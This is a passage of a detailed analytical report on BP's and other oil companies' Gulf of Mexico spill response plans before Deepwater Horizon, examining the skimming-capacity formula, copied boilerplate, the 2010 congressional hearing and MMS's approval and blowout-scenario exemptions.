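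Those assumptions greatly affect the result. Buchholz, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *Oil Spill Response Equipment Capabilities Analysis (Volume II)*, report that aircraft sprayed 972,880 gallons of dispersant and that crews injected about 770,000 gallons at the wellhead. Based on the oil budget's central values, the aerial spraying would have dispersed only about 46,000 barrels, or 1 percent of the oil, and nearly all the rest of the chemical dispersion would have happened at the wellhead. BP's scenarios gave dispersant figures only for aircraft.

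But Buchholz and colleagues also cite a Coast Guard estimate that the aerial spraying dispersed 12 to 18 million gallons of oil (roughly 290,000 to 430,000 barrels). That would be 12 to 18 gallons of oil for each gallon of dispersant, close to BP's planning assumption. The oil budget's scientists chose cautious values for clean-up methods so that responders would not underestimate the oil that remained. They also ranked dispersion among their most uncertain estimates. It is therefore much harder to show that BP exaggerated what its aircraft could do than to show that its skimming figure was unrealistic.

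The Federal Interagency Solutions Group ran 100,000 simulations to see how far such uncertainties could change the budget. The simulations put the "other" oil between 530,000 and 1.5 million barrels with 95 percent confidence. That interval reflects uncertainty about the values in the model but not about the model itself, and the scientists warned that other reasonable models could produce different results.

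Regulators had a precedent for such poor skimming results. In June 1979 the Ixtoc I exploratory well blew out in the Mexican part of the Gulf and flowed for 290 days, releasing about 3.5 million barrels. According to studies cited in the oil budget, crews removed 4 to 5 percent of the oil mechanically, an average of 500 to 600 barrels a day. Ixtoc was in only 165 feet of water, so more of its oil probably reached the surface, where skimmers could reach it. One blowout cannot establish a normal recovery rate, and the National Academy of Sciences describes data on recovery in past spills as scarce and unreliable. Still, Ixtoc was the closest available comparison for a long blowout in the Gulf, and nothing in it suggested that skimmers could keep up with a well.

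### Why the formula gave such high figures

A skimmer can only collect oil that it meets. The amount it meets depends on the width of the path its boom sweeps, the speed of the vessel and the thickness of the oil:

oil met per hour = width of path × speed × thickness of oil

The amount of oil a skimming system encounters depends on the width of its sweep, its speed and the thickness of the oil, not on its pump's rating. The National Academy of Sciences gives the example of a small system that sweeps a path 100 feet wide at 0.75 knots. In 12 hours it covers about 0.2 square miles, and if the oil is 2.5 millimetres thick, it encounters about 8,000 barrels. Oil can be that thick on very cold water, as it was early in the Exxon Valdez spill. On warm water, past spills have usually thinned to about 0.1 millimetres within the first day, and at that thickness the same system would encounter about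 320 barrels. If its pump were rated at 1,000 barrels an hour, the operator could still count 4,800 barrels a day as recovery capacity.

Even the 320-barrel figure holds only for an unbroken sheet of oil. The Academy's committee divided an aerial image of the Macondo slick from 6 May 2010 into squares of 1.6 square kilometres, about the area a skimmer can sweep in a day. Oil thicker than 0.09 millimetres covered at most 41 percent of any square, and that was close to the well. Farther away, the committee thought such oil might cover 5 to 20 percent of the water in areas where oil was concentrated. The Coast Guard describes streamers between a metre and several hundred metres wide. Skimming crews needed aircraft to find and follow them, and had to keep moving to new patches as the oil drifted. The formula credits a skimmer with the same recovery every day of the spill, although the oil becomes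 thinner and more scattered over time.

Waves also mix water into the oil, forming an emulsion that contains less oil per barrel and is harder to pump. Within a few days of surfacing, the oil in many of the blowouts that Buchholz and colleagues modelled had become too thick to skim or disperse. They put the limit at 20,000 centistokes, about 20,000 times the viscosity of water.

Waves also make boom less effective at holding oil, and when they get high enough, crews have to stop work for their own safety. The Academy's committee pointed out that the adverse weather a plan must cover could make skimming ineffective and perhaps unsafe.

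Finally, the tanks fill up. Suppose a vessel has room for 4,000 barrels and is collecting liquid that is one-fifth oil. It has to stop with 800 barrels of oil on board unless the crew can let the water settle and drain it off. If they can't, they lose daylight taking in the boom, meeting a barge or returning to port, unloading, and setting up again.

The 20 percent factor was supposed to cover some of these losses, but a fixed discount on the pump's rating cannot do so because the pump is often not what limits recovery. A skimming system's daily total is limited by how much oil it meets, how much it can pump or how much its tanks can take, whichever is smallest. Replacing a pump with one twice as powerful doubles the operator's credit under the formula, but the vessel will not collect any more oil if it was already collecting all it met. The Academy's committee concluded that an operator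 could meet the standard with enough pumping capacity and still have no effective response strategy.

### The planning-standard defence

Regulators needed a figure they could calculate and audit for hundreds of skimmers without knowing the oil or the weather in advance. The formula's defenders can reply that it was never meant to predict recovery in a particular spill. The National Academy of Sciences agrees that a planning tool needs less detail than a forecast. BP had to use the formula unless it could produce evidence for a different factor, so it could fairly say that 491,721 was the number the law required.

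The wording of Appendix H partly supports this defence. BP wrote that its strategies "may include attempting to skim" with vessels that had a combined capacity of 491,721 barrels a day, which is not a promise to collect that much. It also said that dispersants "may be a viable response option," that it would "make every effort" to respond as effectively as possible, and that response times would depend on weather, sea state and the availability of vessels and crews. News reports were less precise. *Recovery Effort Falls Vastly Short of BP's Promises* (Kindy, 2010) treated the number as a promise and quoted a Louisiana official, John Young, who said of BP, "It's clear they overreached."

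The defence does not cover BP's statement of 22 April, in which the company told the public what it could skim in a spill that had already begun. It is also hard to reconcile with the rule, which lists daylight, waves and emulsification as reasons for the discount and so implies that the remaining 20 percent is what a skimmer could realistically recover. The government's own scientists disagreed with that reading, describing effective daily recovery capacity in the oil budget as what a skimmer could recover in daylight "under ideal conditions."

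BP put no other estimate of skimming in its written scenarios. If 491,721 barrels a day was only a measure of equipment, BP made no false promise in Appendix H, but it also never estimated how much oil it expected to collect. Pump ratings alone cannot demonstrate the quick and effective response that the rules called for, and the plan contained no other evidence that the skimmers would cope with the spill.

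### Attempts at a better measure

After Macondo, BSEE hired the consultancy Genwest Systems to review the formula. Genwest's 2012 report proposed replacing it with the Estimated Recovery System Potential, a calculator that covers the whole skimming operation. It estimates how much oil a system would encounter, based on the system's speed, the width of its boom and an assumed oil thickness. It then accounts for the oil that gets past the skimmer, the water collected with the oil, the vessel's storage and the time spent unloading. It also caps recovery at the pump's capacity. Genwest assumed that the oil would be 2.5 millimetres thick on the first day, 1.3 on the second and 0.6 on the third, so a skimmer's credited recovery can fall as the oil spreads.

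The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the proposal in 2013 and found it "basically sound" and a substantial improvement. But it considered the first-day thickness of 2.5 millimetres too high for warm water, and noted that the calculator assumes crews can find thick oil whenever they are working, so the results are likely to be optimistic. This is especially important for blowouts, because the first-day thickness can apply every day while fresh oil keeps arriving. The committee also recommended using standard laboratory tests instead of discounted manufacturers' ratings. BSEE has since run such tests. McKinney and DeVitis describe 13 of them on seven skimmers, and in another series BSEE measured how recovery changed across four thicknesses of oil.

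Buchholz and colleagues showed how much the new calculation would matter by applying both methods to the same skimmers, leaving out shoreline equipment.

| Region | Existing formula, in barrels a day | Proposed calculator, in barrels a day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Mexico | 3,395,450 | 651,763 | 5.2 |
| Pacific | 1,223,228 | 373,809 | 3.3 |
| Arctic | 593,840 | 201,411 | 2.9 |
| All three | 5,212,518 | 1,226,983 | 4.2 |

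(The study's text says that the existing formula gives a result about 8 times higher in the Gulf and 6 times higher nationally, which does not match its own figures.)

Dividing BP's 491,721 barrels a day by the Gulf ratio gives about 94,000. The conversion is rough because the ratio depends on the skimmers, but it suggests that BP's capacity under the new calculator would have fallen far short of the 250,000-barrel discharge. The lower figure still would not have predicted how little oil skimmers recovered at Macondo, since 94,000 barrels a day is well above the well's peak flow and more than 50 times what they collected.

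Buchholz and colleagues found a similar problem in their simulations. Sending more removal capacity to a spill did not consistently remove more oil, because the amount removed depended more on wind, waves and the condition of the oil. They recommended that operators plan for much more capacity than the discharge seems to require, and combine skimming with dispersants and burning instead of only adding skimmers. They also wanted operators to have aircraft that could reach a spill and assess it within six hours, and sensors on skimming vessels to help crews find thick oil.

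BSEE was considering the new calculator as a replacement when that study appeared in February 2016. In July 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations still required operators to multiply the manufacturer's rating by 20 percent. An operator with good test results may apply for a higher factor, but the regulations do not require an operator with poor results to use a lower one.

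## Copied text, errors and omissions in the plans

BP's regional response plan is 582 pages long. Its skimming figures fill only a few pages, and much of the rest would have suited almost any oil company on almost any coast.

### What fills BP's plan

BP opened the plan with a "quick guide" for the person in charge when a spill begins. The guide is 116 pages long, a fifth of the document. It covers how to estimate the size of a slick, whom to call, how to get approval for dispersants and where contractors keep their equipment. About 17 pages near the end are forms for tasks such as listing nearby hospitals and assigning radio channels, and the next four pages are blank apart from the heading "Notes."

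Much of this is sensible, because most spills are small and a supervisor who finds oil on the water needs a phone number and a report form more than an explanation of blowouts. Lamar McKay, the president of BP America, told Congress in June 2010 that the response plans had been the foundation of the work on the water.

The staff list has 25 positions on the team that would manage a spill, and 17 of them are marked "TBD," for "to be determined," including the safety officer, the information officer and the head of the wildlife branch. BP may have meant to fill these posts once a spill began, but in that case the list was of little use for them.

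The Response Group, the Texas contractor whose copyright line appears on the pages, also had a large part in the response. BP relied on the firm to predict where oil would drift, listed it as the response team's technical specialists, and gave its Houston office as the second of two places where the team could work.

Other passages are general management advice. In the nine pages on response strategy, BP explained the difference between a strategy and a tactic and advised that objectives be attainable, measurable and flexible. It defined "incident objective" twice, three pages apart, in nearly the same words.

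### Walruses and a dead expert

The plan's best-known error is in a table of sensitive wildlife on the seventh page of Section 11. BP listed seven marine mammals: whales, dolphins, manatees, sea lions, seals, sea otters and walruses. The last four do not live in the Gulf of Mexico.

The same table includes kelp beds and log storage sites, and the one before it ranks exposed rocky cliffs among the shoreline types. BP attributed the wildlife table to databases of past cases. The table appears to be a checklist for the whole American coast that nobody had shortened for the Gulf.

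The walrus entry did no harm in itself, because no responder would have searched for walruses. A bigger weakness is that the correct entries give so little detail about location. The table lists "nursery areas" for shrimp and "rookeries; wintering concentration areas" for seabirds, but it does not name a single bay or island. Anyone deciding which marsh to protect first would have had to look elsewhere, for example in the government plans and state atlases that BP linked to.

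BP also named Peter Lutz, a scientist who had died in 2005, as a wildlife expert to consult. The Associated Press reported in June 2010 that some phone numbers in the plan did not work and that a web link for an equipment supplier led to an unrelated Japanese site.

Some details in a document this long will go out of date as people change jobs and websites lapse, and a review is the time to call the numbers and try the links. BP's June 2009 revision still listed Lutz, who had died four years earlier. Anyone who knew the Gulf and read the wildlife table carefully would have removed the walruses. These mistakes suggest that nobody at BP or the regulator had read those pages closely.

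The walruses still got much of the attention. When Representative Edward Markey introduced a bill to make companies update their plans, his staff announced it under the title *Markey Bill to Force Oil Companies to Relocate Walruses* (Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, 2010).

### The same response for a leak and a blowout

The copying in Appendix H is more serious. BP used nearly the same response paragraphs for the 28,033-barrel pipeline leak and for the Mississippi Canyon well releasing 250,000 barrels a day, changing little besides the figures for discharge, skimming capacity and storage.

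A pipeline leak and a blowout call for different plans. After a pipeline leak, responders know roughly how much oil they face, and their main problem is catching it before it reaches a nearby shore. In a blowout, someone has to stop the well, and responders need relief crews, barges to empty the skimmers, and fresh supplies of boom and dispersant for weeks. A plan that uses the same paragraph for both, with a larger number for the blowout, does not address most of these needs.

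### Five plans and one contractor

On 15 June 2010, eight weeks after the explosion, McKay and the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell Oil appeared before a House subcommittee chaired by Markey. The full committee, chaired by Henry Waxman, had asked for all five companies' Gulf plans the week before. In the hearing transcript, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2013), Waxman said that The Response Group had written all five. The table compares the plans, using committee members' statements and questions at the hearing.

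| Company | Worst-case discharge from an exploratory well, in barrels a day | Lists walruses | Lists Peter Lutz | Text on a blowout that the operator cannot shut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 250,000 | Yes | Yes | Assemble a team of experts |
| ExxonMobil | 166,000 | Yes | Yes | Same as BP's |
| Chevron | More than 200,000 | Yes | No | Same as BP's |
| ConocoPhillips | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Same as BP's |
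| Shell | More than 200,000 | No | No | Methods that had already failed at Macondo |

All five companies relied on the Marine Spill Response Corporation for equipment and cited the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant stored in Kiln, Mississippi. By BP's planning assumptions, that stock would disperse about 9,400 barrels of oil, less than 4 percent of one day's flow from the company's worst-case well. Crews at Macondo used about 1.84 million gallons of dispersant, more than 80 times the Kiln stock. Ross Wolfarth, writing for the watchdog site PR Watch, noted that the plans' covers carried the same photographs of oil wells in a different tint for each company.

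Markey told the executives that the contents were "90 percent identical," but did not explain how he measured this. The figure is hard to accept for Shell's plan. A copy from a 2010 lawsuit has a 28-page quick guide, about a quarter as long as BP's, and names people for several posts that BP left open, including the safety officer. The cover credits The Response Group with the graphics, so the firm may have done less of the writing for Shell than Waxman said.

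The two companies still used some of the same wording. Each introduced its quick guide as "a concise set of easy-to-follow instructions," and each defined a sheen on the water in almost the same terms. They also shared a flaw that could have mattered more than the references to walruses.

Both companies gave responders a table for estimating how much oil is in a slick from its colour. The thickest oil listed is "dark," meaning oil 0.002 millimetres thick, or 1,332 gallons per square mile. Neither table has a row for black oil, although both companies explained in the accompanying definitions that dark oil is not black or dark brown and that fresh black oil is thicker.

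A slick that covers one square mile and is 0.1 millimetres thick, which is typical of warm water after a day, holds about 1,600 barrels. A responder who used the "dark" row, the nearest one available, would report 32. BP warned that colour alone cannot reveal the thickness of very thick oil, and it preferred direct measurement where possible. The official estimate of 5,000 barrels a day at Macondo was based on the plume at the broken riser, not this table. Shell credited the numbers to a Coast Guard field guide from 2000, which suggests that the omission did not start with the contractor. But both companies put the table in their plans without adding the row needed for a large spill.

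### What the executives answered

Markey began with the walruses, which he said had not lived in the Gulf for three million years. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, replied that it was "an embarrassment that they were included." He said they came from a larger study of marine mammals, and that regulation prescribed much of what went into a response plan. John Watson of Chevron also pointed to the regulator's guidelines. The rules required operators to show what their oil might harm, but that did not justify listing animals that do not live in the Gulf.

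Tillerson said that Lutz's scientific work had not died with him and that the phone numbers in ExxonMobil's plan were all valid. Markey later called the numbers "long-disconnected." James Mulva of ConocoPhillips conceded that companies should update their plans more often, but said that his company looked to the institution for support, not necessarily to the individual. That is a fair point if someone else at the institution answers the phone and knows what to do. Responders dealing with oiled animals need a person to advise them, however good the earlier research was.

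Bart Stupak, who led the committee's investigations, focused on how much space ExxonMobil's plan gave to different topics. Its 40-page media appendix included 13 prewritten press releases and talking points on more than 65 subjects. It also scripted a reply to questions about criminal charges, which was that the event "was clearly an accident." By Stupak's count, the plan gave nine pages to removing oil and five to protecting wildlife and other resources. Page counts are a crude measure, and the other four companies had short media sections. But the appendix shows that ExxonMobil could prepare in detail for part of a spill when it wanted to.

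Stupak then asked how ExxonMobil could handle 166,000 barrels a day when BP, with the same contractors, could not handle the 40,000 that officials at the time thought Macondo was releasing. Tillerson first said that the company would respond "to the maximum extent practicable," a phrase from the law. When Stupak pressed him, he said of large spills that "we are not well equipped to deal with them," and that the industry had never claimed otherwise. He argued that companies therefore had to put their effort into prevention.

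The admission did not contradict ExxonMobil's written assurance to the committee that it was ready to meet all the commitments in its permits, including those for the worst case. Tillerson explained that a permit does not guarantee that the company will contain the oil or keep it off the shore. An operator could therefore meet every commitment in its response plan and still fail to control the spill. Tillerson said the worst-case figure was in the plan because the government required ExxonMobil to calculate it.

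If Tillerson's reading was right, the companies had listed equipment and promised to try. Few readers would have taken the plans that way. Mufson and Eilperin (2010) reported in the Washington Post that the companies had assured the government they could handle spills much larger than Macondo, and that the Minerals Management Service had approved every plan.

Republicans on the committee objected that no one from the regulator was testifying. Steve Scalise of Louisiana got all five executives to confirm that the agency had approved their plans, and asked why nobody from it had come to explain. He also disputed McKay's statement that the response had been "pretty effective." He had been in Grand Isle, Louisiana, four days earlier, where oil was getting behind the boom and into the marshes. He said local officials sometimes waited five days for an answer to a question.

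### No method for stopping the well

The plans' most important omission was a method for stopping a deepwater blowout. In a passage that Waxman read out, BP wrote that if neither the crew nor a remote safety system could control the source of a spill, it would activate its response plan and "assemble a team of technical experts to respond to the situation." ExxonMobil's plan had the same sentence with the company name changed, and Waxman said that Chevron's and ConocoPhillips's plans did too.

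BP's strategy section lists five steps under "Control the Source": complete an emergency shutdown, fight the fire, make temporary repairs, transfer the product and carry out salvage. These steps suit a leaking tank or a damaged platform, but none would stop oil flowing from a well 5,000 feet down after the blowout preventer has failed. BP listed 12 people for source control, more than for most other jobs, but had not worked out what they would do.

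BP had not broken the rules by leaving out an appendix on source control, since they did not require one. Operators could reasonably cover stopping a well in their drilling documents instead of their spill cleanup plans if those other documents dealt with it, but the regulator had exempted many Gulf operators from describing a blowout in their exploration plans. Joe Barton of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, defended the executives as the people best able to fix the problem, but he agreed with Waxman about the plans. He said a company could not have a plan to "cross your fingers and hope a blowout preventer works."

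Eliot Engel of New York asked McKay why BP seemed to be trying a new technique every day. McKay answered that the upper part of the blowout preventer should have come free but had not, and that 4,300 feet of kinked riser blocked the way in from above. "I don't think anyone could predict that," he said. BP could have prepared for a failed blowout preventer by building equipment to cap a well or capture its oil at the seabed, even if nobody could have predicted the exact wreckage. Mulva recommended spending on such equipment and said that, for the moment, a relief well was the only certain remedy.

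Michael Doyle of Pennsylvania asked why companies did not drill the relief well at the same time as the main one. Tillerson replied that this would double the risk, because most blowouts happen on the way down and the second well would pass through the same unknown rock. Watson agreed that it would not make drilling safer. Their objection has some force, but only against drilling both wells at once. It does not justify omitting from the plan which rig would drill a relief well, how long that would take and what the company would do in the meantime.

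### The case for shared plans

Tillerson defended the similarity of the plans. He said companies in the Gulf share boats, boom and skimmers, and their plans look the same "because in fact they call upon the same resources." He thought the industry should have a single plan, since it would need everything available no matter whose well had failed. Parker Griffith of Alabama compared the plans to those of airlines and to the way emergency rooms all over the country treat chest pain. Wolfarth was critical of the companies but also saw nothing wrong in principle with planning similar responses to similar disasters.

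This is a good argument for sharing much of the text. Five plans don't need five different descriptions of the same skimmer. Common forms and job titles help people from several companies work together, and if one company learns how to protect a marsh, the others should copy its method.

The comparison with emergency rooms shows the limits of the argument. Doctors treat chest pain in similar ways because they have seen what works in many patients, and they still examine each one. The oil companies had no such experience of stopping a deepwater blowout, and their shared sentence about technical experts did not describe how to stop one. Their wells also differed, even though the companies used the same contractor and drilled in the same sea. Each well has its own depth, pressure and distance from shore, and its operator has to plan for those itself.

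Each company's plan also counted on equipment that another company's spill could tie up for months. At the hearing, the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips said they had offered everything they had to the Macondo response. Two weeks later, Waxman, Markey and Stupak wrote to ask those three companies and Shell what would be left for another spill. They noted that the Marine Spill Response Corporation was already using its equipment for BP, and that responders had moved reserves from the west coast and Alaska (letter summarised in Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, *Waxman, Markey, Stupak Question Oil Companies on Spill Response Plans*, 2010). A moratorium had halted deepwater drilling by then, which lowered the risk of a second blowout.

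Copying also made mistakes harder to catch. If five companies had each worked out how to respond to a blowout, one of them might have noticed that none of the steps would stop the well, and a regulator comparing the filings could have asked the others about it. Because one contractor supplied the text, a mistake in one plan was likely to be in several. The regulator could easily have taken the matching plans as a sign that the industry had studied the problem and settled on an answer.

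## How regulators approved the plans and waived blowout scenarios

MMS approved BP's revised regional plan on 21 July 2009, three weeks after the date on the plan. Under the Oil Pollution Act, the government had to review each response plan, require changes to any that fell short and approve any that met the law's requirements. Approval meant only that officials had found that a plan met those requirements, and did not guarantee that the response would work.

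Approval gave an operator little protection after a spill, because the Act bars companies from avoiding liability by arguing that they followed an approved plan. The 1997 rules also let an operator work for up to two years while MMS reviewed its plan, if the operator certified in writing that it could respond to its worst-case discharge.

### What MMS asked for

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) explained what it wanted in notice to lessees 2006-G21, *Regional and Subregional Oil Spill Response Plans* (2006), which replaced its 2002 guidance. The notice outlines a plan of 22 sections and ten appendices, with a short instruction for each. At the start, MMS asks for a plan that shows the operator is ready for an "efficient, coordinated, and effective response," but its detailed instructions are much less demanding. Most are to describe, discuss, list or provide something.

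The operator had to supply an equipment inventory, or links to its contractors' websites if those sites gave the same details. It could prove it had contracts by signing a statement MMS had drafted. It had to explain how it would meet the requirements for drills and where it kept the records, but it did not have to report how past drills had gone. It also had to discuss how well dispersants work over time, but MMS set no standard of evidence. Skimming capacity was calculated with the 20 percent formula. MMS never asked how much oil the operator expected to recover, or asked for evidence from a past spill that the methods would work.

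A few instructions came closer to testing the plan, such as those calling for a 30-day blowout scenario and estimates of response times. The operator also had to explain how it would provide enough storage for skimming "to continue without interruption." BP's listed storage would have lasted about 15 hours in its largest scenario, which was reason enough for regulators to send the plan back.

MMS asked operators for very little on source control. The notice has one sentence on the subject, which required them to "briefly describe the general procedures" for controlling the source of a spill as soon as possible. It asked for more detail on pipelines, which operators had to list in a table with 14 columns.

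The notice also explains some of the similarities between the companies' plans. MMS encouraged operators to follow its headings and numbering, and BP and Shell both introduced their quick guides with MMS's phrase "a concise set of easy-to-follow instructions." MMS also warned operators not to substitute contractors' manuals for "the individual organizing and planning necessary" for an adequate plan, but it then approved several companies' plans even though they shared much of their text.

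MMS did not always enforce its own requirements for what a plan had to contain, so its review was loose even as a check for completeness. It required plans to name every member of the spill management team, with enough people to fill each position around the clock, but BP had left most positions open. It also required a current list of outside experts, and BP's list included one who had died.

### Who read the plan

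Operators sent one copy of each plan to the Plans Section of the MMS regional office in New Orleans. When they revised a plan, they had to identify the changed pages. This saved time but let reviewers skip the unchanged pages, which may be how some mistakes survived from one revision to the next. MMS approved an earlier version of BP's plan on 14 November 2008, eight months before it approved the June 2009 revision.

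To read all 582 pages in the 14 working days between 30 June and 21 July, one person would have had to cover about 40 pages a day, along with any other work. Checking the skimming and storage figures would have taken much less time.

The Coast Guard had no part in approving offshore operators' plans. In 1991 an executive order by President George H. W. Bush, implementing the Oil Pollution Act, gave tanker plans to the Coast Guard and offshore facility plans to the Interior Department. The officers who would direct the response to a blowout therefore did not have to agree that the operator's plan was workable. State and local officials were also largely absent from spill planning. Before the spill, elected officials did not regularly attend the committees that wrote the government's plans for each stretch of coast (Grossman 2011, summarising the National Commission's report).

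### The blowout scenario BP did not have to file

Federal rules already called for exploration plans to include a blowout scenario like the one that all Gulf operators had to file from June 2010. Operators had to give the flow rate, total volume, duration and relief-well details, and discuss whether collapsing rock might plug the hole and whether crews could stop the flow from the surface. BP's regional plan lacked most of this.

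In notice 2008-G04, the Minerals Management Service's *Information Requirements for Exploration Plans and Development Operations Coordination Documents* (2008), the agency limited this duty in the Gulf to five cases. The Macondo wells fell outside all of them. (A development plan, in the table below, is the filing an operator makes before producing oil from a field.)

| When MMS required a blowout scenario | Why Macondo fell outside |
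|---|---|
| The work could affect Florida | MMS's rules did not count Florida as an affected state for this site |
| The work was close to the Flower Garden or Stetson coral banks | The site was outside both protective zones |
| The operator would install a surface facility in more than 1,312 feet of water, or one serving wells that deep | BP and MMS did not count a drilling rig as a surface facility |
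| The operator was filing a first development plan, or certain later ones, affecting Louisiana | BP was filing an exploration plan |
| The operator was filing a first exploration or development plan, or certain later ones, affecting Texas | The site was off Louisiana |

The rules for when a plan needed a blowout scenario did not closely match the danger. The water at Macondo was almost four times as deep as the threshold at which a production platform needed one. A first exploration plan for a similar well off Texas would also have needed one. For Louisiana, the notice cites a federal rule that lets states specify the information they need to review offshore projects, so part of the list seems to reflect what each state had asked for.

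The Associated Press' *Rule change helped BP on Gulf project*, published two weeks after the explosion, reported that MMS introduced the exemption in April 2008. BOEM, one of the agencies that replaced MMS, also attributes the limits to the 2008 document in the June 2010 notice that ended them. But MMS's list of what was new in the 2008 notice included protected species, seismic surveys and minor technical amendments, and did not mention blowouts, so the exemption may be older.

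MMS would not explain the exemption on the record. An official who asked not to be named told the Associated Press that some elements of the scenario were impractical for some deepwater projects. It is hard to see which elements those would be. The flow and the time needed for a relief well are difficult to estimate before drilling, but BP had already estimated the flow elsewhere in the same filing and had allowed 100 days to drill each of its planned wells.

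Robert Wiygul, an environmental lawyer in Mississippi, called the omission outrageous and said MMS could not change the law by telling companies to ignore it. His practical objection is stronger than his legal one. The regulations allowed MMS to limit the information in exploration plans to what it needed to ensure compliance with the law, and the agency cited that power in the notice. But it is questionable whether MMS could sensibly decide that it did not need a blowout scenario for a well in 5,000 feet of water.

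BP replied that it had been prepared anyway, and its spokesman, William Salvin, said its 582-page regional plan had "sufficient detail in it to deal with a blowout." The Associated Press compared the plan with the requirements for a blowout scenario and found that it did not cover them all. BP's answer is adequate for boats, boom and telephone numbers, which a regional plan can list for every well in the Gulf, but not for stopping the well, for which the plan offered only to assemble experts.

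A blowout scenario would at least have shown the officials who approved the well how long a blowout was likely to last. It would not have prevented the accident, and BP could have filled it with standard text.

### What BP told MMS about Macondo

The 52-page exploration plan has little more than a page on oil spills. BP named its two main clean-up contractors and listed where they kept equipment. It also compared its worst-case figure for Macondo, 162,000 barrels a day, with the figure of 300,000 for another exploratory well in the regional plan then in force. Because the Macondo figure was smaller, BP did not have to revise the regional plan.

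BP then certified that it had "the capability to respond, to the maximum extent practicable," to a worst-case discharge from the new wells. The sentence came almost word for word from notice 2008-G04, in which the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had printed it with blanks for the company's name and the date of approval. After the spill, critics, including the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted, quoted the line as an example of BP's overconfidence. BP was still responsible for what it signed, but MMS could have asked for evidence of this capability instead of a signed statement.

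The certificate also depended entirely on the earlier approval. BP reasoned, in MMS's words, that because it could respond to the worst case in its approved regional plan, it could respond to a smaller one at Macondo. If the regional plan exaggerated what skimmers could do, every exploration plan that cited it contained the same mistake. MMS also told operators that blowout rates for exploratory wells were "speculative," and that they should not ordinarily replace the regional plan's figure with a new one unless the new one was substantially larger.

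BP mentioned a relief well only once, to state that it had "the financial capability to drill a relief well," again using MMS's wording. It did not say which rig it would use or how long the drilling would take.

BP wrote that it was "unlikely that an accidental surface or subsurface oil spill would occur," and repeated this with small changes in its discussions of water quality, fisheries, fish habitat and seabirds. For beaches, wetlands and wildlife refuges, it accepted that a spill could do harm but expected "no significant adverse impacts" because of the distance to shore and its ability to respond. Calling a spill unlikely was reasonable for a single well, since large blowouts are rare. But BP's prediction about the effects of a spill relied on clean-up capacity that MMS had accepted without testing.

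BP's plan, which MMS approved, also gave four different distances from land. It put the wells 48 miles away on one page, 49 on another, and about 190 in two places. In the section on oil spills, BP wrote that the work was within ten miles of the coastline.

BP could write detailed instructions for the kinds of emergency it had experienced. It spent about five pages on preparing the rig for a hurricane, including putting televisions and computers on the floor. BP considered no alternatives that might reduce the environmental effects, consulted no outside agency or person about those effects, and named one regulatory specialist as the author of the whole environmental analysis.

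MMS declared the filing complete on 10 March 2009 and approved it 27 days later, within the 30 days allowed by the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, the main law on offshore leasing. In its approval letter, MMS warned BP to take care while drilling because of signs of shallow gas and possible water flow, but did not mention oil spills.

### Environmental reviews and the spills they assumed

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. An agency may use a categorical exclusion to exempt a class of decisions that it believes will not normally have significant effects. The Interior Department had one for most exploration plans in the central and western Gulf, and MMS applied it to Macondo, approving the wells without writing an environmental assessment for the site.

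The justification was that MMS had already studied drilling in the region in broader reviews before it sold the leases. Those reviews assumed much smaller spills. Juliet Eilperin reported in the Washington Post in May 2010 that one of them estimated a large spill from a platform would be no more than 1,500 barrels. In another, MMS put the most likely size of a large spill at 4,600 barrels, an amount Macondo released in less than two hours at its peak. MMS expected most of the oil from a spill that size to disappear within ten days, probably without reaching land.

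An agency can reasonably use a likely spill to estimate the ordinary effects of a leasing programme, since pipeline leaks are far more common than blowouts. But someone also has to study the rare large spill. The broader reviews left it out, and the exemption meant that nobody studied it for the individual well either. MMS held response plans in which companies calculated discharges of more than 100,000 barrels a day, but it used those figures to check the number of skimmers and not in its environmental work.

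MMS could exempt the well because it had already done a regional review. BP cited spill data and drift calculations from an earlier MMS review, published in 2002, to support its statement that oil was unlikely to reach the coast.

The National Commission criticized these exemptions, writing in a passage Grossman quotes that they "took no account of the Gulf's remarkable fisheries" or of the beaches that tourism there depends on. The exemptions also helped companies expand drilling quickly.

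### Staff, revenue and lobbying

Many people blamed a shortage of staff. An Interior Department safety board reported in September 2010 that MMS had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 54, and that many inspectors felt undertrained. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) reports that during the spill MMS had at most four or five employees in Houston overseeing BP's attempts to stop the well, and that one of them compared the experience to standing in a hurricane.

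These figures cover rig inspection and response supervision, not plan review. Overwork could explain why nobody noticed the mention of walruses in the plan. It is a weaker explanation for the blowout exemption, which senior officials adopted as policy, and for the acceptance of BP's skimming capacity, which followed from the agency's own formula. A larger staff applying the same guidelines would probably have caught more errors, such as wrong telephone numbers, but still approved the plan.

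Another explanation is that MMS had conflicting duties. It reviewed plans but also leased tracts and collected revenue, so delaying a plan could delay government income. The Interior Department later split the agency because of this conflict. Critics often cite the scandal of 2008, when the department disciplined eight MMS employees for accepting gifts from energy companies and, in some cases, having sex with the companies' employees. The scandal shows that parts of MMS were far too close to the industry, but the Associated Press reported that the investigation concerned the Denver office, so it is weak evidence about the New Orleans staff who handled response plans.

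The industry also lobbied against stricter rules. On 14 September 2009 BP wrote to the Interior Department that it did not support "extensive, prescriptive regulations" and preferred voluntary programmes, which it said had been very successful. The letter was about a proposed rule on safety management, not response plans, and MMS had already approved BP's exploration plan five months earlier and the regional plan in July. Unredacted suggests that such lobbying may be why the exploration plan treated the threat of a spill so lightly, but the dates don't fit a direct link. The letter is better evidence of general pressure on MMS than of the reason for either approval.

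That pressure also came from politicians and the public, who wanted offshore development, according to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*. Carrigan expected attention to return to energy costs as concern about the spill faded. The National Commission judged the regulations inadequate for deepwater drilling but wrote that blame was "best not assigned to MMS alone," in the passage reprinted as *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011). If Congress and successive administrations wanted more drilling and did not pay for more oversight, even an agency with only one duty might have approved the same plans.

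### How much choice the law left

MMS could also argue that it had no choice, since the law obliged it to approve any plan that met the requirements. Two lawsuits are relevant to this argument.

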